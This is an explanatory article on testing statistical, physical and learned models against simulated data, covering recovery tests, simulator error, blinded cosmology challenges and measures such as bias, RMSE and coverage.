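# Testing scientific and learned models against simulated data: error, bias and the limits of the check

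## What it means to test a model on simulated data

Scientists often test a model on simulated data. They choose some values, write a program that generates data from them, and see how closely the model recovers those values. Because they set the right answer themselves, they can score the model exactly. Statisticians, weather forecasters, cosmologists, psychologists and engineers all do this, and AI researchers do much the same when they test a robot or a software agent in a simulated world. The practice is close to routine in medical statistics. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) found at least one simulation study in 199 of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*.

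The *candidate model* is the model under test. It can be a set of equations, a statistical procedure or a trained neural network. The *simulator* is the program that makes the artificial data from inputs and parameter values that the tester picks. A parameter is a number that sets how a model behaves, such as the strength of gravity. The *ground truth* is the value or mechanism that the tester puts into the simulator. *Nature* is the real process that the scientist wants to understand. The test uses no data from nature, so a good score shows that the candidate agrees with the simulator, and any conclusion about the world needs a further argument.

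### Why the truth has to come from a simulator

A model's error is its value minus the true value, and for most questions that scientists care about, nobody knows the true value. NIST, the US standards institute, treats the error of a measurement as unknowable in that case. The error can be known when the reference is a value that someone has assigned to a measurement standard. For example, a laboratory with a certified one-kilogram weight can find out how far off its scales are. A simulator gives testers the same kind of assigned value for quantities that have no measurement standard, such as how fast a person learns from rewards or the wind at every point in the atmosphere next Tuesday.

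Some quantities can be compared directly with reality, but the measurement has its own error. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard for this case, which *Verification and Validation* (2021) applies to simulations of turbulence. The engineer subtracts the experimental value from the simulated one and calls the result the comparison error. This places the model's error only within an interval around that figure, and the interval widens with the uncertainty in the inputs, the numerical solution and the experiment.

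Another, more modest reason to start with simulated data is that a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when they don't. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) recommend checking that a method works under its own assumptions before applying it to real data, and note that simulation is often the only feasible way to do this.

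### Predicting outputs and recovering parameters

The test comes in two forms. In one, the tester compares the candidate's predictions with the simulator's outputs. Weather scientists use a well-developed version, called an observing system simulation experiment, to judge an instrument before anyone has built it. They begin with a "nature run", a long, uninterrupted forecast by a good weather model, and treat it as the true state of the atmosphere. Privé and Errico describe the next steps in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*. The researchers extract from the nature run what the existing instruments and the planned one would have recorded, then add realistic errors because the extracted values are perfect. They feed the results into a different forecasting model and compare its forecasts with the nature run.

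The nature run soon drifts away from the actual weather, but this does no harm. Schlatter (2006), in *Using a Nature Run as Truth Versus a Succession of Analyses*, describes it as "a separate universe" and requires only that its long-run statistics match those of the real atmosphere. That requirement is still demanding. For instance, testing a satellite laser that measures wind takes a nature run with realistic clouds, because thick cloud blocks the beam.

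The other form is the *recovery test*, in which the candidate has to estimate the parameter values that produced the simulated data from those data alone. Psychologists use it on models of learning. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe a task in which a person chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80%. In one of their models, the person keeps a running value for each machine and, after each play, moves that machine's value a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward just received. This fraction is called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, a machine's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when it pays out 1.

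A participant's learning rate can't be observed directly, but a researcher can simulate a player whose learning rate is known. In an example from *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, the virtual player has a learning rate of 0.2 and an "inverse temperature" (how consistently the player picks the machine it values more) of 3. When the researcher fits the model to the player's recorded choices, the estimates should be close to 0.2 and 3. If the estimated learning rate were 0.5 instead, the researcher could learn very little from an estimate of 0.5 for a real participant.

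One successful recovery isn't enough, since the method may have succeeded by luck or may work only for some parameter values. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends repeating the exercise, paying special attention to parameter values that are plausible given the real data. To get such values, the analyst fits the model to the real data and draws parameter values from that fit, then simulates data from them.

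### A ball dropped from 10 metres

A falling ball is about the simplest example that has all the parts of a test on simulated data. The program simulates a ball dropped from a height h of 10 m without air resistance. The tester sets gravity, g, to 9.81 metres per second squared, and the program calculates the fall time, t = √(2h/g), as 1.428 seconds. It then adds *noise*, random variation that differs between repeats, to imitate an imperfect stopwatch. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, so a typical reading is off by about that much in either direction.

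The candidate model is the same formula turned round, g = 2h/t². It receives the height and the noisy time and infers gravity. This is a recovery test, with 9.81 as the ground truth. (In the other form of the test, the tester would give the candidate g and h, ask it for the time, and compare its answer with the simulated readings.)

Suppose the stopwatch reads 1.448 seconds, which is 0.02 seconds too long. The candidate formula then gives 9.54 for g. A reading of 1.408 seconds gives 10.09. Because the formula squares the time, a 1.4% error in the time becomes an error of about 2.8% in g, or roughly 0.27. A single drop that gives 9.54 is therefore almost no evidence against the formula.

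The tester can simulate many drops and average the estimates. The uncertainty of an average is its *standard error*, which for independent repeats equals the standard deviation of the single results divided by the square root of their number. With 100 drops, the standard error falls from 0.27 to about 0.03, but the standard deviation of the single estimates stays at about 0.27 however many drops the tester runs. *Theory of random measurement errors* lists confusing these two quantities among the common misuses of error theory. A user needs the standard deviation to judge how far one estimate is likely to stray, while the tester needs the standard error to judge how precisely the simulations have determined the average, and so how small a *bias* (an average difference between estimate and ground truth) they could reveal.

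de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, did a grander version of this with real balls alongside the simulated ones. The real data were video recordings of sports balls falling about 35 m from a bridge in Vancouver. For the simulated data the researchers programmed five balls with drag coefficients of their own choosing and recorded heights 15 times a second, the same rate as the video. Their candidate was SINDy, an algorithm that searches a library of possible terms for a short equation that fits the motion. On simulated falls without noise it recovered the true equations almost perfectly. On the real drops, when the researchers let it treat each ball separately, it gave most of them an equation in which acceleration depended on height. The researchers could tell that this term was spurious because the physics of falling is old and well understood. In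 a field where nobody knows the equations yet, the simulated half of the study would have looked just as good, and the fault in the other half would have been much harder to spot.

### Answers that come as probabilities

The formula for g returns one number, but many candidates return a range of possible values with a probability for each. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that an analyst gives to the possible parameter values before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the set after taking the data into account.

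Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, use a thrown ball as an example. Their simulator takes a throwing angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement noise, and returns the distance. The prior covers plausible angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Given an observed throw of 13 m, the posterior has two separate peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while one in between goes further. A model might therefore pass one form of the test and fail the other, predicting distances perfectly but being unable to tell which of the two angles the thrower used.

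For many simulators, nobody can write down the probability of a given output, so the usual formula for the posterior can't be used. *Simulation-based inference* avoids this problem by running the simulator many times and learning from the results. Deistler and colleagues draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw at each one, and train a neural network on the 1,000 pairs of angle and distance. The trained network can then take any new distance and immediately return an approximate posterior over the angle.

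That network is a *learned model*, one whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from handwritten equations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, as the best-known scientific example. Simulated tests are more useful for learned models because these models have no derivation that a reader could check line by line. The tests also need more care, because the training data may come from the simulator too, as all of it did for the thrown ball.

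### The simulator's own error

Suppose that for some quantity the candidate model gives 102, the simulator gives 100, and the value in nature is 95. The test on simulated data shows an error of 2. The error that matters is 7, and the missing 5 belongs to the simulator:

error against nature = error against the simulator + the simulator's own error

(102 − 95) = (102 − 100) + (100 − 95)

This holds for any candidate and any simulator because the simulator's value cancels out. The three numbers only have to describe the same quantity under the same conditions.

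The signs of the errors matter. A candidate that gives 98 is also 2 away from the simulator, but on the other side, so its error against nature is 3. One that gives 100 gets a perfect score but is wrong by 5. The correct answer, 95, gets the worst score of the four. A simulated test can therefore rank candidates in the wrong order when the simulator's own error is as large as the differences between them. If other evidence shows that the simulator is within 1 of nature, though, a candidate that differs from the simulator by 2 is wrong by between 1 and 3, which may be precise enough for the user.

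Recovery tests add a complication, because the candidate works from different data in simulation than in reality. The formula g = 2h/t² averages very close to 9.81 on simulated drops, but would average somewhat less on real ones because air slows a real ball. The simulator has the right gravity and the candidate inverts its equation correctly, but the simulator leaves out air resistance, so the fall times it gives the candidate are too short.

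Statisticians have a standard way of writing this error down. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed that an analyst fitting a computer model to real observations should include the model's own shortfall as an explicit term. In the notation of *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) it reads

y(x) = η(x, φ) + δ(x) + ε

where y is the observation under conditions x, η is the output of the computer model with physical parameters φ, ε is noise, and δ is the discrepancy. The discrepancy runs from the simulator to nature, so in the example above it is −5. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes it as the systematic difference that remains even when the parameters have their best-fitting values. Leaving it out has a cost. The fit then pushes the parameters away from their true values to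 make up for the model's faults, a danger that *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) gives as the reason for including the term.

The analyst can estimate δ only from real observations. A simulated test contains none, so running more simulations cannot help estimate it. Privé and Errico list this first among their criticisms of the weather experiments, whose results apply only within the simulated system.

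### Verification and validation

Engineers split the question of whether to trust a simulator into verification and validation. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* repeats an old formula that defines verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

The falling ball shows the difference. Suppose the programmer doesn't use the exact formula for the time, but moves the ball forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed it had at the start of each step. Because the ball speeds up during the step, this underestimates how far it falls, and it lands after 1.48 seconds instead of the exact 1.428. With steps of 0.01 seconds it lands after 1.433, and smaller steps bring the time closer still to the exact value. Checking that the answer converges in this way is a typical part of verification. A tester who skipped it would put 1.48 seconds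 into g = 2h/t², get about 9.15, and wrongly blame the formula.

Validation, rather than verification, tests whether a ball falling without air is a good stand-in for the real ball, and the answer depends on what the simulator is for. Leaving out the air may cause little error for a steel ball dropped 10 m but would give badly wrong results for a feather. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

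NASA uses a separate word, calibration, for adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with some standard of comparison. Statisticians instead call a probability or interval calibrated when it is right as often as stated. For example, calibrated 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and statisticians can check this in a simulated test by counting how many do.

NASA calls the standard of comparison the referent. It can be the real system, a similar system, or another simulation of higher fidelity. Engineers often have good reason to choose a simulation, for example when the real system has yet to fly. But the comparison then measures one simulator against another, and the result leaves out the better simulator's own error, as it did in the example with 102 and 100.

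## Building a simulated test and hiding the answer

A badly planned simulated test can mislead people for years. The rule that a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, needs about ten events (such as deaths) per variable came from one simulation study. Researchers have cited the rule more than 8,000 times, and many adopted it as a minimum sample size, but the study later failed to replicate. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to argue that a simulation study is an experiment and needs as much care as any other.

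### The ADEMP plan

The plan they recommend comes from Morris and colleagues, who named it ADEMP after its five parts: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. Siepe and colleagues work through all five on a small example in which a researcher treats 50 people, leaves another 50 untreated, and measures everyone before and after. To see whether the treatment worked, the researcher can compare the two groups' "after" scores or how much each group changed. A third analysis, called ANCOVA, predicts the "after" score from the treatment and the "before" score, and estimates from the data how much weight to give the "before" score. The two simpler analyses fix that weight at 0 and 1, respectively.

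The aim in the example is to find which analysis detects a real effect most often without too many false alarms. Morris and colleagues distinguish tests that show a method can work at all from tests meant to break it. Absurdly extreme data are acceptable for breaking a method, but recommending one to practitioners requires data like theirs.

The data-generating mechanism is the process the simulator uses to produce data, and testers usually spend the most planning time on it. They can draw data from a formula or resample a real data set. Resampling keeps the quirks of real data, but the ground truth is then whatever that data set contains. If a drug trial found a small, statistically insignificant effect, every resample comes from an imaginary population in which the drug really has that effect. Drawing from a formula gives testers full control, including the freedom to pick values that no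 real study would produce. Of the 97 studies in Morris and colleagues' sample that used formulas, 69 took no parameter values from data. The most careful study, by contrast, drew its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses.

The tester also has to decide what to vary. Siepe and colleagues use three sizes of treatment effect (0, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations) and three correlations between the "before" and "after" scores (0, 0.5 and 0.7), and run all nine combinations. Running every combination shows whether the influence of one factor depends on the other. When there are too many combinations to run, Morris and colleagues suggest varying one factor at a time, using the results to predict what an untried combination will give, and then running that combination to check the prediction.

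An *estimand* is the quantity that a method is supposed to estimate, and it is easy to get wrong. Two analysts can fit logistic regressions to the same trial, one adjusting for the patients' age and one not, and get different answers on average without either making a mistake. The adjusted analysis estimates the treatment's effect among people of the same age, and the other estimates its effect across the whole population. In logistic regression, these are different numbers. A tester who scored both analyses against a single true value would call a sound method biased. Of the 64 studies in Morris and colleagues' sample that set out to estimate something, 13 never stated their estimand.

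Choosing the methods to compare is partly a matter of fairness. Morris and colleagues recommend including serious competitors, and sometimes a flawed method if it is widely used. Siepe and colleagues warn that researchers who favour a method may choose simulated data that suit it. Crashes can also distort the comparison. If a method returns no answer on the hardest data sets, and the tester drops those data sets for that method alone, its average score comes from easier data than the other methods' scores. One remedy is to test the whole procedure, including what an analyst would try next when the first model fails.

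Performance measures are the scores used to judge a method. Siepe and colleagues first measure the false alarm rate, which should be 5% in simulations without a real effect, and then *power*, the share of real effects detected. The order matters because a method that raises more false alarms will also detect more real effects. They ran 10,000 repetitions of each combination, enough to keep the Monte Carlo standard error (the uncertainty from running a finite number of simulations) of these rates to at most half a percentage point.

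All three analyses kept the false alarm rate close to 5% and showed almost no bias, but their power differed. When the "before" and "after" scores were uncorrelated, comparing the changes had the least power. At a correlation of 0.7, it had more power than comparing the "after" scores alone, and ANCOVA had the most. A tester who had simulated only one of these correlations would have missed this reversal and might have recommended the wrong one of the two simpler methods.

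### Preregistration

Simulated data can be generated quickly, so a researcher who dislikes a result can change the conditions and rerun the study, and readers see only the published version. To limit this, Siepe and colleagues turned the five parts into a template called ADEMP-PreReg, with questions, explanations and sample answers under each heading. The researcher fills it in before running the study and can upload it to a public archive that records the date. Of the 100 psychology papers that Siepe and colleagues reviewed, only 8% justified the number of repetitions, and almost two-thirds had no available code.

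Researchers may still depart from the plan if they do so publicly. Siepe and colleagues raised the number of repetitions in their example after noticing that the registered number did not guarantee a precise enough estimate of power, and they reported the change.

Outsiders can't easily verify that a researcher preregistered a simulation study before running the simulations. Preregistration also doesn't hide the answer from the person who fills in the template, who usually knows the ground truth and often runs the methods that have to find it. Morris and colleagues list as a common pitfall the failure to separate the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. Even if the code keeps the two separate, the analyst may not do so in their own thinking.

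### Why testers hide the truth

The falling ball shows how knowing the answer can spoil a test. The slow reading of 1.448 seconds gave 9.54 for g. The analyst knows that the tester put in 9.81, so the result looks wrong, and it is easy to suppose that perhaps people stop the watch slightly late and the readings are 0.02 seconds too long. Subtracting 0.02 seconds gives 9.81. But the 0.02 seconds was only random noise in that one drop. On the next drop the watch reads 1.408 seconds, and the corrected formula gives 10.38, which is further from the truth than the plain formula's 10.09. An analyst who didn't know the answer would have had much less reason to add the correction.

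Analysts can bias a result without being dishonest. *Blind Observers of the Sky* (Brieden, Gil-Marín and colleagues, 2020) traces this bias to the decision to stop looking for errors. No one can check an analysis for every possible fault, and people accept a result sooner when it agrees with what they expect. The remedy is to hide the answer until the analysts have finished their checks and frozen their method. In a 1990s search for a rare kaon decay, particle physicists excluded the region of the data where the signal would appear until they had fixed the experiment's free parameters.

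Hiding the answer in real observations takes some ingenuity, because the analysts need the data. Cosmologists have altered the entries in a galaxy catalogue, shifted the statistics they compute from it, or added a secret offset to the final parameter values, which they can remove quickly but also by accident. Hiding the answer is much simpler with simulated data, because one group can run the simulator, keep the inputs secret, and give another group only the outputs. Researchers have usually called this a blinded test, and some now call it a masked test.

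Smith, Burtin and colleagues (2020), in *The Completed SDSS-IV Extended Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey*, tested the same models on open and masked simulations. The models estimate how fast cosmic structure grows from the positions of quasars, which are very bright, distant galactic cores. When the analysts knew the cosmological parameters of the simulated universe, the models recovered the growth rate to within 3%. On the masked simulations the estimates scattered more widely. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts have to assume a set of cosmological parameters to turn a quasar's redshift (the stretching of its light by cosmic expansion) into a distance, and the assumed parameters were wrong for the masked simulations. The wider scatter therefore need not mean that the analysts had tuned the models toward the known answer on the open simulations. The analysts of a real survey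 don't know the right parameters either, so the masked results are a better guide to how accurate the models will be on real data.

### The 2020 galaxy power-spectrum challenge

Galaxies cluster, and the pattern depends on a handful of numbers that describe the universe. Cosmologists have mostly estimated these numbers from *two-point* statistics, which measure how many more pairs of galaxies lie at each separation than a random scatter would produce. The power spectrum carries the same information in a different mathematical form. Analysts have plenty of room for tuning, because the theory that connects the power spectrum to the cosmological numbers has about ten adjustable coefficients, and they must also choose the smallest scale at which to trust the theory.

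Nishimichi, D'Amico and colleagues (2020), in *Blinded challenge for precision cosmology with large-scale structure*, hid the answer from the analysts by splitting the work among three teams. A team in Japan drew three cosmological parameters at random from bell curves centred on the values measured by the Planck satellite, but four times as wide as Planck's uncertainties. It simulated about a hundred times the volume of the galaxy survey it was imitating, so that random error would be too small to hide a fault in the theory. Two teams based mainly in the United States then estimated the parameters from the power spectrum, without knowing how the Japanese team had placed galaxies in the simulation. All three teams had agreed to publish the results whatever they were and to change nothing after the reveal. Both analysis teams recovered all three parameters with errors below 1%. The paper doesn't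 print the true values, so other groups have been able to take the same test since.

### The Beyond-2pt challenge

On small scales, gravity makes galaxy clustering too complicated to describe with pairs of galaxies alone, and cosmologists have invented many statistics to capture the rest. Krause, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *A Parameter-Masked Mock Data Challenge for Beyond-Two-Point Galaxy Clustering Statistics*, extended the 2020 challenge to these newer methods. They gave the teams simulated galaxy catalogues instead of a finished power spectrum, so each team had to test its own measuring code as well as its theory. The two most important numbers were Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ8, a measure of how clumpy the matter is.

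The organisers simulated dark matter and placed galaxies in its dense clumps, called halos, using a *halo occupation distribution*, a rule for how many galaxies a halo of a given mass contains. They made catalogues at three levels of realism. "Real-space" catalogues list the galaxies' actual positions. In "redshift-space" catalogues, each galaxy appears slightly shifted because astronomers infer distance from redshift, which a galaxy's own motion alters. Each of these two levels had ten simulated boxes, all with the same hidden parameters. The third level was a single "light cone", which imitates a survey by covering a bounded patch of sky and showing more distant galaxies at earlier times.

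Seven teams submitted eight analyses. One, BACCO, used the power spectrum and served as the two-point benchmark. Two used effective field theory, which represents unknown galaxy physics with free coefficients. One of these applied it to pairs and triplets of galaxies, and the other to the whole three-dimensional map. Another team trained a neural network on simulated pairs and triplets. The remaining analyses sorted regions by density, measured distances to nearest neighbours, counted cosmic voids by size, and mapped the galaxies around those voids.

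The organisers told the teams what kind of universe and what general kind of galaxy rule to expect, but not the parameter values or the details of the rule. Each team wrote down its analysis choices, the checks it had to pass before asking for the answer, and anything it thought might go wrong. It then sent in its posterior, and the organisers replied with the relative error in Ωm and σ8 but not the true values, so later entrants can still use the catalogues. The organisers revealed most of the results in a joint video call under labels such as "Team Blue", and any team could withdraw afterwards without being named, though none did. Teams could revise their analyses after the reveal, but they had to label the revision and keep the original result beside it.

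| Catalogue | Analyses | Result before any revision |
|---|---|---|
| Real space, ten boxes | BACCO, both field-theory analyses | σ8 within the 95% interval of a single box |
| Redshift space, ten boxes | BACCO, field theory (pairs and triplets), density regions, nearest neighbours, neural network | Ωm and σ8 within the one-sigma region |
| Light cone, one catalogue | Field theory (pairs and triplets), both void analyses | Ωm within the 95% interval; field theory also recovered σ8 |

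The real-space comparison was the easiest of the three. The map-based method couldn't yet fit all the cosmological parameters, so the organisers gave its team the true values of all but σ8, along with the starting conditions of one box. The other two teams had already submitted full fits and then repeated them with the same values fixed.

### How ten boxes expose a bias

Suppose that an unbiased analysis of one box typically misses the truth by σ, its standard deviation, and reports σ as its error bar. About 32% of such analyses would miss by more than σ through bad luck alone, so a single box can't expose a bias of that size. The challenge therefore used the average of the measurements from ten boxes, whose random scatter is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 0.32σ. The teams kept the error bar of a single box. A miss of one error bar is then a miss of

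σ ÷ (σ/√10) = √10 ≈ 3.16

standard deviations of the average. Only 0.16% of a normal distribution lies that far out, counting both sides. A team that misses by a full error bar therefore very probably has a faulty model or has left something out of its uncertainty.

A result inside the error bar doesn't show that an analysis is unbiased. An unbiased analysis should usually land within about a third of a bar of the true value. One that lands 0.6 of a bar away has missed by 1.9 standard deviations, and chance would produce a miss at least that large only about 6% of the time, yet it still counts as a recovery. Needlessly wide error bars make the test even easier to pass, and Krause and colleagues say that the results don't establish whether the stated uncertainties were right.

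### What the teams learned from the reveal

The BACCO team's estimate of σ8 was a full error bar from the truth. It still counted as a recovery, but by the √10 argument the team recognised it as a miss of about three standard deviations. The team identified its *emulator*, a neural network trained to reproduce the output of slow simulations quickly, as a likely cause. The emulator predicts three components of the power spectrum, which together describe how clustering varies with the angle to the line of sight. Its typical error is about 0.5% in the first component, 1% in the second and 10% in the third, called the hexadecapole.

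The team had listed underestimated emulator errors as a possible problem, and it had found no conflict between fits with and without the hexadecapole. However, its earlier tests had used a volume about nine times smaller than one of these boxes, so random noise was about three times larger and could hide the emulator's error. The team had also made too small an allowance for the hexadecapole. After the reveal, it left out the hexadecapole, which moved its estimate by about half an error bar, and judged the new result unbiased.

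While the true answer was hidden, the team saw a shift of half an error bar as agreement, but once they knew the answer, they took the same shift as a reason to prefer one version of the analysis. They may well be right, but masking is meant to prevent this kind of choice, and the team says the fix needs further tests.

The team that counted voids by size made a different mistake. Its method constrains three parameters poorly, and the team had restricted these to a narrow range around the values Planck measured. The simulated universe differed from ours, and its true values lay well outside that range. The effect was small, since with a wider range the central estimate of Ωm stayed about the same and its uncertainty grew from 12.7% to 15.6%. On real data, the restriction would probably have gone unnoticed.

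The void researchers also found that hiding the answer can make people too cautious. Their early fits, which included smaller voids, implied a density of galaxies that didn't match the catalogue, so they lost confidence and discarded the smaller voids. After the reveal, the early fits turned out to be closer to the true answer than the later ones, with smaller error bars.

### What the organisers kept easy

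During trial runs on an earlier set of catalogues, several teams realised that the true values of the hidden parameters probably lay outside the range on which their emulators had trained. The teams then agreed on a common range that three families of emulators could all handle, and the organisers generated new catalogues inside it. This made the contest possible, and the range was still much wider than the range allowed by current observations. The challenge therefore didn't test how an emulator behaves when the true values lie outside its training range, or whether the team would notice, though the trial runs suggest that some teams would.

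The organisers also kept to recipes for placing galaxies that were already broadly in the literature, and write that they "by no means attempted to confound" the participants. They had told everyone that the galaxies followed a halo occupation distribution, which gave an advantage to the three analyses whose models share that assumption. They left out the observational flaws of a real survey, such as uneven sky coverage. A harder test could have used a rule for placing galaxies that none of the teams had modelled.

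## Measuring error and bias

The last part of an ADEMP plan is the choice of performance measures. Suppose the tester runs the simulator n times with the same ground truth θ, and the candidate returns an estimate θ̂ each time. The average of these estimates is m. Most scores describe how the estimates are distributed around θ. Each score is uncertain, because another n runs would give a slightly different one.

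### Bias and scatter

The bias is the average estimate minus the truth:

bias = m − θ

Bias matters most to people who will combine many results, because averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove bias. Relative bias, (m − θ)/θ, lets a tester compare conditions with different true values. It is undefined when θ is zero, and it can be large when θ is close to zero even if the bias is small.

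The *empirical standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimates:

S = √[ Σ(θ̂ − m)² / (n − 1) ]

where Σ means adding up over all the runs. It is the right measure for comparing the precision of methods that are both roughly unbiased. On its own it can mislead, since a method that halves every estimate also halves S. The Monte Carlo standard error of the bias is the standard error of the average m:

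Monte Carlo standard error of the bias = S/√n

The falling ball has a bias that few people would expect. The stopwatch errors average zero, and the formula g = 2h/t² is exactly right for the simulated ball, yet the estimates of g come out slightly too high on average. The two readings in the earlier example, one 0.02 seconds too long and one 0.02 seconds too short, gave estimates 0.269 below the truth and 0.281 above it. The average of these two errors is about +0.006. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, a close approximation is

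bias ≈ 3g(σ/t)² = 3 × 9.81 × (0.02/1.428)² ≈ 0.006

The scatter of a single estimate is about 2gσ/t, or 0.27.

With 1,000 simulated drops, the Monte Carlo standard error is 0.27/√1,000, or about 0.009, which is larger than the bias of 0.006. About a quarter of such tests would give a negative estimate of the bias. With 40,000 drops, the standard error falls to 0.0014, and the bias is about four standard errors from zero.

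Bias depends on the scale used to measure it. The measured times have no bias, but the values of g calculated from them do. *Performance Measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on simulation, points out that a non-linear conversion like this one generally changes the bias and the other scores. The result for the ball also changes if the tester uses the median instead of the mean. Half of the readings are too long and half too short, so half of the estimates of g fall on each side of 9.81, and the median estimate is exactly right. Median scores suit a method that usually does well but occasionally makes huge errors, because a few such errors can dominate an average.

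### Mean squared error

Someone who will get only one estimate cares about how far off it is likely to be, whether the cause is bias or bad luck. The *mean squared error* measures both together:

MSE = Σ(θ̂ − θ)²/n = bias² + variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from m, which is almost exactly S². The equation holds because each error is the bias plus that run's deviation from m, and the deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when the tester squares the errors and sums them. The square root of the MSE, the *root mean squared error* or RMSE, is easier to read because it has the same units as the estimate.

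For the ball, the bias contributes less than 0.05% of the MSE. A much larger bias can still have little effect on the RMSE. *Performance Measures* simulates a trial that assigns whole schools to a treatment, with a true average effect of 0.30 across schools. Ordinary linear regression overestimates this effect by 0.082, more than a quarter of its size, because larger schools benefit more and regression gives them more weight. Yet its RMSE is 0.238, only 11% higher than the 0.214 of a method with no noticeable bias.

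That ranking depends on the size of the trial. If the trial were 16 times larger, the scatter of both methods would fall to about a quarter, but the regression's bias would not change. Regression's RMSE would then be about 0.100, which is 86% higher than the other method's 0.054. A tester who uses RMSE to recommend a method should therefore simulate data sets of several sizes.

### Coverage

Many candidates return an interval as well as an estimate, and coverage is the share of runs in which the interval contains the ground truth. It is the right measure when users will act on the interval, for example by rejecting any value outside it. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and coverage of 99% usually means the intervals are wider than they need to be.

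Coverage can be wrong because the intervals have the wrong width or the wrong centre. To check the width, the tester can compare the method's average stated standard error with the empirical standard error S. *Semiparametric Inference for Functional Difference-in-Differences* (2026) reports the ratio of the two, which should be 1, and the bias divided by S, which should be 0. It also counts every run in which the method crashes as a miss, so crashing on hard data can't raise a method's coverage.

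The effect of a wrong centre follows from the bell curve. If the width is right, coverage depends only on the size of the bias relative to the standard error:

| Bias ÷ standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% |

White (2010), in *simsum*, gives an example of a real bias that does almost no harm. White simulated 1,000 survival data sets in which a fifth of the values of each of two variables were missing, and estimated a variable's effect, which had a true value of 0.5. Discarding every incomplete record gave a bias of 0.017 with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the bias was only about a ninth of the empirical standard error, 0.151, and coverage was 94.3%, within Monte Carlo error of 95%. The better reason to avoid this method was its lower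 precision, since multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values, had an empirical standard error of about 0.13.

Coverage tests one interval at a time, and checking a whole posterior takes rank-based methods.

### Choosing the number of runs

Coverage is a share, like power or the success rate of a robot, and the Monte Carlo standard error of any share C is

√[ C(1 − C)/n ]

Turned round, the formula gives the number of runs needed for a chosen precision. To pin a coverage of about 95% down to a standard error of half a percentage point, the tester needs

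n = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 runs

A share near 50% is the hardest to measure. It takes 10,000 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.5 points, which is why Siepe and colleagues ran that many. With the more common 1,000 runs, the standard error of a 95% coverage is about 0.7 points, so *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) warns against making much of one-point differences.

The number of usable runs may be smaller than the number the computer performs. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* simulated animal studies, each followed by a human study only if the animal result met a given criterion. To ensure 10,000 human studies under the strictest criterion, the researchers had to simulate 400,000 animal studies.

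For bias, the corresponding formula is n = S²/(target standard error)². The tester usually has to estimate S from a small pilot. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. For the ball, reducing the standard error to 0.002, a third of the bias, takes about 19,000 drops.

White checked these formulas by repeating the 1,000-data-set study 250 times. For the method that discards incomplete records, the formula gave a standard deviation of 0.00474 for the measured bias across repetitions, and the observed value was 0.00479.

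Two methods are easier to compare when both analyse the same simulated data, because the same random errors then affect both. Suppose a second formula for the ball multiplies every estimate of g by 0.9994 to remove the bias. On the same drops, the two formulas always differ by about 0.006, so ten drops are enough to see the difference. With separate drops for each formula, it would take tens of thousands. Finding out which formula is closer to 9.81 still takes a long simulation, because the shared errors cancel only in the difference between the two estimates.

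When learned models are slow to run, testers have to accept fewer repetitions. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studied neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. It used 50 runs per scenario to score how well various procedures recovered the true ranking of a table's variables by importance. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Its Monte Carlo standard error was typically between 0.003 and 0.026, depending on the definition of importance, but it reached 0.128 in the worst case, where a gap of 0.1 between two procedures could easily be chance. According to the study, 50 runs may be too few to resolve every small difference. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used a pilot to choose the number of runs in advance, 150 or 200 for the networks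 and 500 for the established methods, and kept to those numbers after the main results came in.

More runs don't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) objects to ordinary significance tests in simulation studies because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough runs. The ball's bias is usually "not significant" after 1,000 drops and highly significant after 40,000, though in both cases it is 2% of the scatter of one drop. Siepe and colleagues suggest first deciding how large a difference would be relevant, then choosing enough runs to make the Monte Carlo standard error clearly smaller than that. Runs beyond this number waste computing time that could be used to test more conditions.

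### Bias in units of the real experiment's uncertainty

Whether a bias matters depends on the precision of the real experiment, so the natural measure is the bias divided by the uncertainty expected from the real data. If each simulated data set is the same size as the real one, this is the ratio in the coverage table.

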